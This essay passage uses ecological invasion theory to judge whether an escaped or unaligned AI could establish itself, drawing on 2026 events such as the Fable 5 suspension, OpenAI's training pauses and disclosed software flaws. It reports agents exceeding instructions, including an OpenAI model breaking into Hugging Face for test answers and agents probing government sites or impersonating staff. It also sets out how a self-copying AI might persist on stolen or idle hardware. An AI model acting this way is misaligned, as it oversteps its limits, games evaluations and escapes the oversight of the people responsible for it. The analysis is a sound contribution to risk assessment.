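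The residents seem to have taken up most of this new capacity. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity because prices change, but these rates suggest that the largest users have at least kept their share. This fits the earlier example, in which new data centres doubled total capacity and an unaligned system's share rose by only one percentage point.

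Yet many chips sit mostly idle. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* describes a report by Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud costs. Cast AI found that organisations use about 5% of their capacity in GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Chips can be both scarce and idle because companies hoard them. TechNewsWorld explains that new chips take a long time to arrive, so companies feel it is riskier to give up capacity they may not be able to get back than to overpay for it. The hoarding then adds to the shortage. In January 2026 Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserved time on one type of GPU by 15%, citing supply and demand.

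A chip with low average utilisation may never be free for long. A GPU that works for 72 minutes a day, for example, has a utilisation of 5%, but its owner may need those minutes at unpredictable times. Cast AI has a commercial reason to emphasise waste, and its figure may not apply to the leading AI developers, who could be using much more of their capacity.

Idle chips are closer to reserves than to free resources, because a newcomer has to pay for them or break in. They are a little like the nitrate under Montana's undisturbed turf, which seedlings apparently could not reach. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* describes networks that make idle chips easier to rent. Owners connect their spare machines, the network checks what each can do, and customers can run jobs without knowing where the hardware is. An AI with money might find such a network useful, but so would thousands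 of ordinary customers, whose jobs would use up the idle time.

The first condition therefore holds in a crude sense. The second depends on how much idle capacity an intruder could use without the owner noticing, which utilisation figures do not measure. An intruder may find less usable capacity at a company that uses 5% of its chips and monitors them closely than at one that uses 80% and never checks.

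### What a newcomer needs to live on

As Tilman's theory implies, a newcomer that needs few resources can establish itself on a small surplus. The computing power an AI needs for a given level of performance has fallen very quickly.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

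Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. It cites a second in which token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. (A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies usually charge by the token.)

Two commenters on Roodman and Bye's post raised doubts that bear on an escaped AI. Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall is due to investors subsidising AI companies' losses. An AI running its own copy would get no such subsidy, so it would have to cover the true cost of running the model, not just the price customers pay. Another reader argued that finished work also requires retries and checking, whose cost probably falls more slowly than that of a benchmark answer.

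Running a model also requires a machine of some minimum size. *The Next Ecology*, an essay by a writer worried about self-copying AI, puts the hardware for running a leading model at something like a million dollars. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, hardware for the same capability would cost about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of answering a question. A model has to fit into a computer's memory before it can answer anything, so the cost of the smallest workable machine could fall more slowly.

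Cheaper AI also helps the residents. Suppose an escaped AI earns $10 for a task that costs it $5 to perform. If its costs fall 13-fold and competition cuts prices by the same factor, its profit per task falls from $5 to 38 cents, so it needs 13 times as much work to make the same total profit. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that at most nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, and many of them would compete for that work.

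An AI that runs on stolen computers does not have this problem, because it has nothing to sell. If its machines can run 40 copies today, a 13-fold fall in the requirements per copy would let them run 520, more than the critical number of about 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example. A population could therefore pass such a threshold through falling requirements alone, without any upheaval or any increase in the resources that residents leave unused.

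### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. DW reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 the next day.

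This looks like a disturbance that removes one or two strong residents and leaves the rest unharmed. It freed some of the customers' work but no computers, because Anthropic kept its own and could run older models on them.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, concludes from traffic on OpenRouter that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, took that work. OpenRouter is a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run a copy. The table shows each developer's percentage of the tokens that customers sent. The last row is the sum of the post's figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

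| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |

Z.ai gained more than twice as much share as Anthropic lost, and most of its gain seems to have come from other Chinese developers. The five Chinese companies had a combined share of about 67% before the suspension and about 66% at its end. So the suspension let in at most one newcomer and did not shift the overall balance between American and Chinese models.

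Measured in total tokens, Anthropic's loss looks smaller still. Its traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the suspension to 5.63 trillion two weeks later, a drop of about 5%. That was still well above the roughly 4.6 trillion in the first week of June, before it released Fable 5. GLM-5.2 reached about 2.1 trillion tokens a week. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to GLM-5.2, that would explain only about 15% of GLM-5.2's traffic. OpenAI's traffic rose by about 0.6 trillion, also more than Anthropic lost.

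The dates point the same way. In the three days after the suspension, traffic to GLM-5.1, Z.ai's older model, stayed below its usual level. It rose sharply only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Two of those three days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. The release of a cheap and capable new model therefore explains the timing better than the loss of Fable 5 does. (The zeros in the table seem to count only GLM-5.2. On the post's own daily figures, GLM-5.1 had a little over 1% of the traffic in the second week of June.)

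The suspension could still have helped indirectly. Experts cited by the Reuters reporters Chen and Soni thought the restrictions on Anthropic, together with the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had increased demand for GLM-5.2. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters that developers increasingly saw a risk in relying only on American companies' models. But GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as the leading American models, so it would probably have attracted customers anyway.

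GLM-5.2 went from nothing to almost 7% of a large market in two weeks because developers on OpenRouter can change models with little effort. Larger companies are slower. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of the AI company Hugging Face, told Chen and Soni that businesses typically need several months to move their AI systems. An 18-day gap is too short for such customers to switch, just as a four-week opening is too short for a seedling that needs six weeks to root. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few companies had come to depend on it.

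Established rivals could also respond. Soon after the order, Fortune (2026) reported that Japan was considering turning to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. Customers who need a trusted supplier will probably replace one well-known company with another, leaving newcomers only the customers who care less about trust.

It is hard to tell whether GLM-5.2 persisted. By mid-July, with Fable 5 available again, Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, according to another article in Fortune (2026). This continued a longer trend, in which American models' share of the platform's traffic fell from about 70% a year earlier to about 30% by late August. In the same article, the five leading developers by traffic were Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot. Z.ai was not among them, so its foothold may have shrunk as newer Chinese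 models arrived.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped training its newest models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause, which lasted two weeks according to Fortune (2026), followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face that involved an OpenAI model. The second lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which puts its start at 20 September. But Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites.

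A pause in training lowers a resident's uptake, but it does not give others access to the unused resources. Unlike a ploughed field, which is open to any seed that lands on it, an idle data centre is open only to those whom the owner admits or who can break in. OpenAI still controlled its computers and could use them for other work, so the pause gave rivals at most some extra time.

The value of that time depends on how far behind the rivals are. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months earlier. If OpenAI makes no progress for 11 days and its rivals continue as before, a six-month lead shrinks by about 6%. A single pause of this length therefore makes little difference. If all the leading developers paused for three months and no one else did, the lead would halve.

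That second calculation assumes that followers can advance without the leaders. Fortune's June article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusations are right and distillation is important to the followers' progress, a long pause by the leaders would slow the followers too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause.

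The pauses also removed a possible source of newcomers. OpenAI stopped training because its own agents had acted in ways it did not intend, so the paused system was both a resident and a potential invader. Grasslands have no good equivalent, though the nearest is a farmer who stops sowing a crop because it has started to spread into the neighbours' fields.

After the first pause, OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. According to Fortune, staff must stop the training run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, faster detection raises the share of agents lost in each round, and so the number needed for growth. It may also make short pauses more frequent, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause again. As long as the idle computers stay secure, frequent pauses slow the company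 down without helping an intruder.

### Flaws disclosed and flaws repaired

A flaw in widely used software could give an unaligned AI access to computers it does not own. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws, through Project Glasswing. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high-severity and critical flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos.

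The flaw was already in the software before it was found, but few people or none could use it. Once it is disclosed, owners learn what to repair and attackers learn where to look. Disclosure is therefore likely to create an opening while exposure is higher, followed by a lasting fall in exposure.

Whether exposure really rose depends on how quickly people made the repairs. If disclosures come at a steady rate, the number of disclosed flaws still waiting for repair is

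*U* = *d* × *T*

where *d* is the number disclosed each month and *T* is the average repair time in months. At the old record of 370 a month and an average repair time of one month, 370 flaws would be waiting. At 1,300 a month, the same repair time would leave 1,300. But if defenders cut the average to about nine days, only 370 would be waiting, as before. The rise in disclosures could thus have made computers much more exposed or no more exposed at all, and Emberson's count does not include repair times.

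An average repair time would also hide the slowest repairs. Software makers often publish a flaw and its fix together, so a careful company can install the fix within hours, while a neglected server may stay vulnerable for years. Some home devices, such as the routers and television boxes in botnets, never get a fix. If 95% of computers get a fix within a week and 5% never do, each new flaw adds to a permanent stock of vulnerable machines.

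In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This makes a large wave of attacks on individuals unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about hidden intrusions, since people who don't know that someone else controls their router or computer can't report it to a pollster. The polls also don't measure attacks on companies.

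Reports of attacks using AI have become more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The AI carried out some of the attack work in 13 of the 80 cases (16%) in 2025 and in 79 of the 177 (45%) in 2026. The database counts published reports, so greater interest from journalists and security firms could account for part of the rise. In most of the 289 cases since 2023, the AI only assisted a person; it ran the attack on its own in 25.

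Both trends could be real. Defenders may have repaired flaws fast enough to protect most people while attackers found more uses for AI against the remaining targets. This would fit a pattern in which the number of vulnerable computers was falling but those left were becoming easier to reach.

### What has arrived so far

Open-weight models raise propagule pressure more than anything else in these events. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one, copies can exist in many countries at once, and no government order can switch them all off the way the US order switched off Fable 5. Developers cannot enforce safeguards on copies that other people run.

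They also arrive late, which gives defenders some time. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had roughly the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Fortune rates DeepSeek's V4 as on par with leading American models from February and March 2026. According to a later Fortune article (2026), by late August many people expected a larger version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to rival some of the best American models in hacking, and feared that industry was unprepared.

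How much the lag helps defenders depends mainly on how quickly they repair flaws. Suppose a leading model finds 1,000 flaws for defenders, and an open-weight model that can find the same ones appears four months later. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws each month, about 63 are left when it appears. If they repair half every three months, about 400 are left. With monthly halving, most of the opening has closed before the open-weight model appears, much as the nutrients at Golf Lake no longer helped zooplankton that arrived two weeks late. The lag gives less protection once a flaw is public, because an attacker with a weaker model can read about it.

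An open-weight model does nothing until someone runs it, so it is more like a packet of seed than a seedling. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that were already running exceeded their instructions. The most serious was at Hugging Face, where, according to *The Next Ecology*, an OpenAI model broke into the company's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Condon says the incident raised fears that the industry was losing control.

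The other events had smaller results. OpenAI's agents found already public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In October, agents in a test by Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI reports that the agents reached no private data.

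None of these incidents needed an upheaval. People had given the agents computers, a task and an internet connection, and the agents used these in ways nobody intended. A theory of unused resources does not explain such cases well, because the agents were running on resources their developers supplied. They are more like a garden plant that sends a shoot under the fence while the gardener is still watering it. If the gardener stops watering, the shoot will die unless it has grown its own roots.

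None of the accounts of these incidents describes a copy of a model that kept running outside its developer's or user's control, so they are evidence about entry but not about persistence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly judged that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly start small deployments without permission but could not make them highly robust.

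*The Next Ecology* forecasts that self-replicating models will exist by the end of 2027. The writer thinks that leading models need too much hardware for escape to be practical yet, but that open-weight models are already capable enough to be a threat once they become cheap to run. Such models might then support themselves through paid work and hacked servers, experiment on their own copies, and keep whichever versions spread best. The writer also argues that such a population would limit how far people could safely slow AI development, because it would keep improving in the meantime.

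This is one person's view, and the date rests partly on an answer from an AI forecasting service. The argument about hardware costs is reasonable, but it leaves out most of the competition from residents. By the time a self-copying model can run on a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, the residents will have far stronger models to search for it and will be able to do most of the work it could sell. The forecast is more convincing for neglected, undefended servers than for the wider economy.

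### When the conditions coincided

A lasting invasion requires all four conditions to hold for the same newcomer and the same resource. The table applies these conditions to the main events.

| | Unused resources | Within reach | Arrival in time | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Many idle chips | Unmeasured | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers' work | Yes | Yes, by GLM-5.2 | Uncertain |
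| OpenAI's pauses | Perhaps idle computers | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Disclosed software flaws | Computers awaiting repair | Yes, for able attackers | Depends on repair times | Unmeasured |
| Hugging Face incident | None needed | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

The suspension comes closest to meeting all four, but the newcomer was a commercial product that customers chose openly. An unaligned system might enter the same way, by being cheap and useful. People would then give it resources willingly, as Christiano accepted they might, and its success would depend more on their trust than on a gap left by others.

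June 2026 is the most useful month to examine because several changes overlapped, making it the best candidate in these two years for the equivalent of a meadow dug and fertilised in the same week. Two leading models were offline for more than half the month, organisations disclosed a record number of serious flaws, and Z.ai released what CAISI considers probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The US government also held back the public release of GPT-5.6 from 25 June, according to the dates in *The Next Ecology*.

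The June events resemble the Buxton experiment only in part, because the two changes affected different resources. At Buxton, fertiliser and disturbance acted on the same seedlings. In June, the suspension made customers' work available, while the disclosures exposed computers. The two changes would have reinforced each other only if the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had slowed the repair of flaws.

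Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that defenders fell behind. The company says other publicly available models could find the flaws shown in the demonstration that seems to have prompted the order, and that defenders use such models every day. But Anthropic was disputing the order and had an interest in presenting its models' abilities as ordinary. The flaws were also minor, and finding harder ones may have required the models that were unavailable. Repair times for serious flaws before, during and after the 18 days would show whether defenders fell behind, particularly if organisations that lost access were compared with those that never had it.
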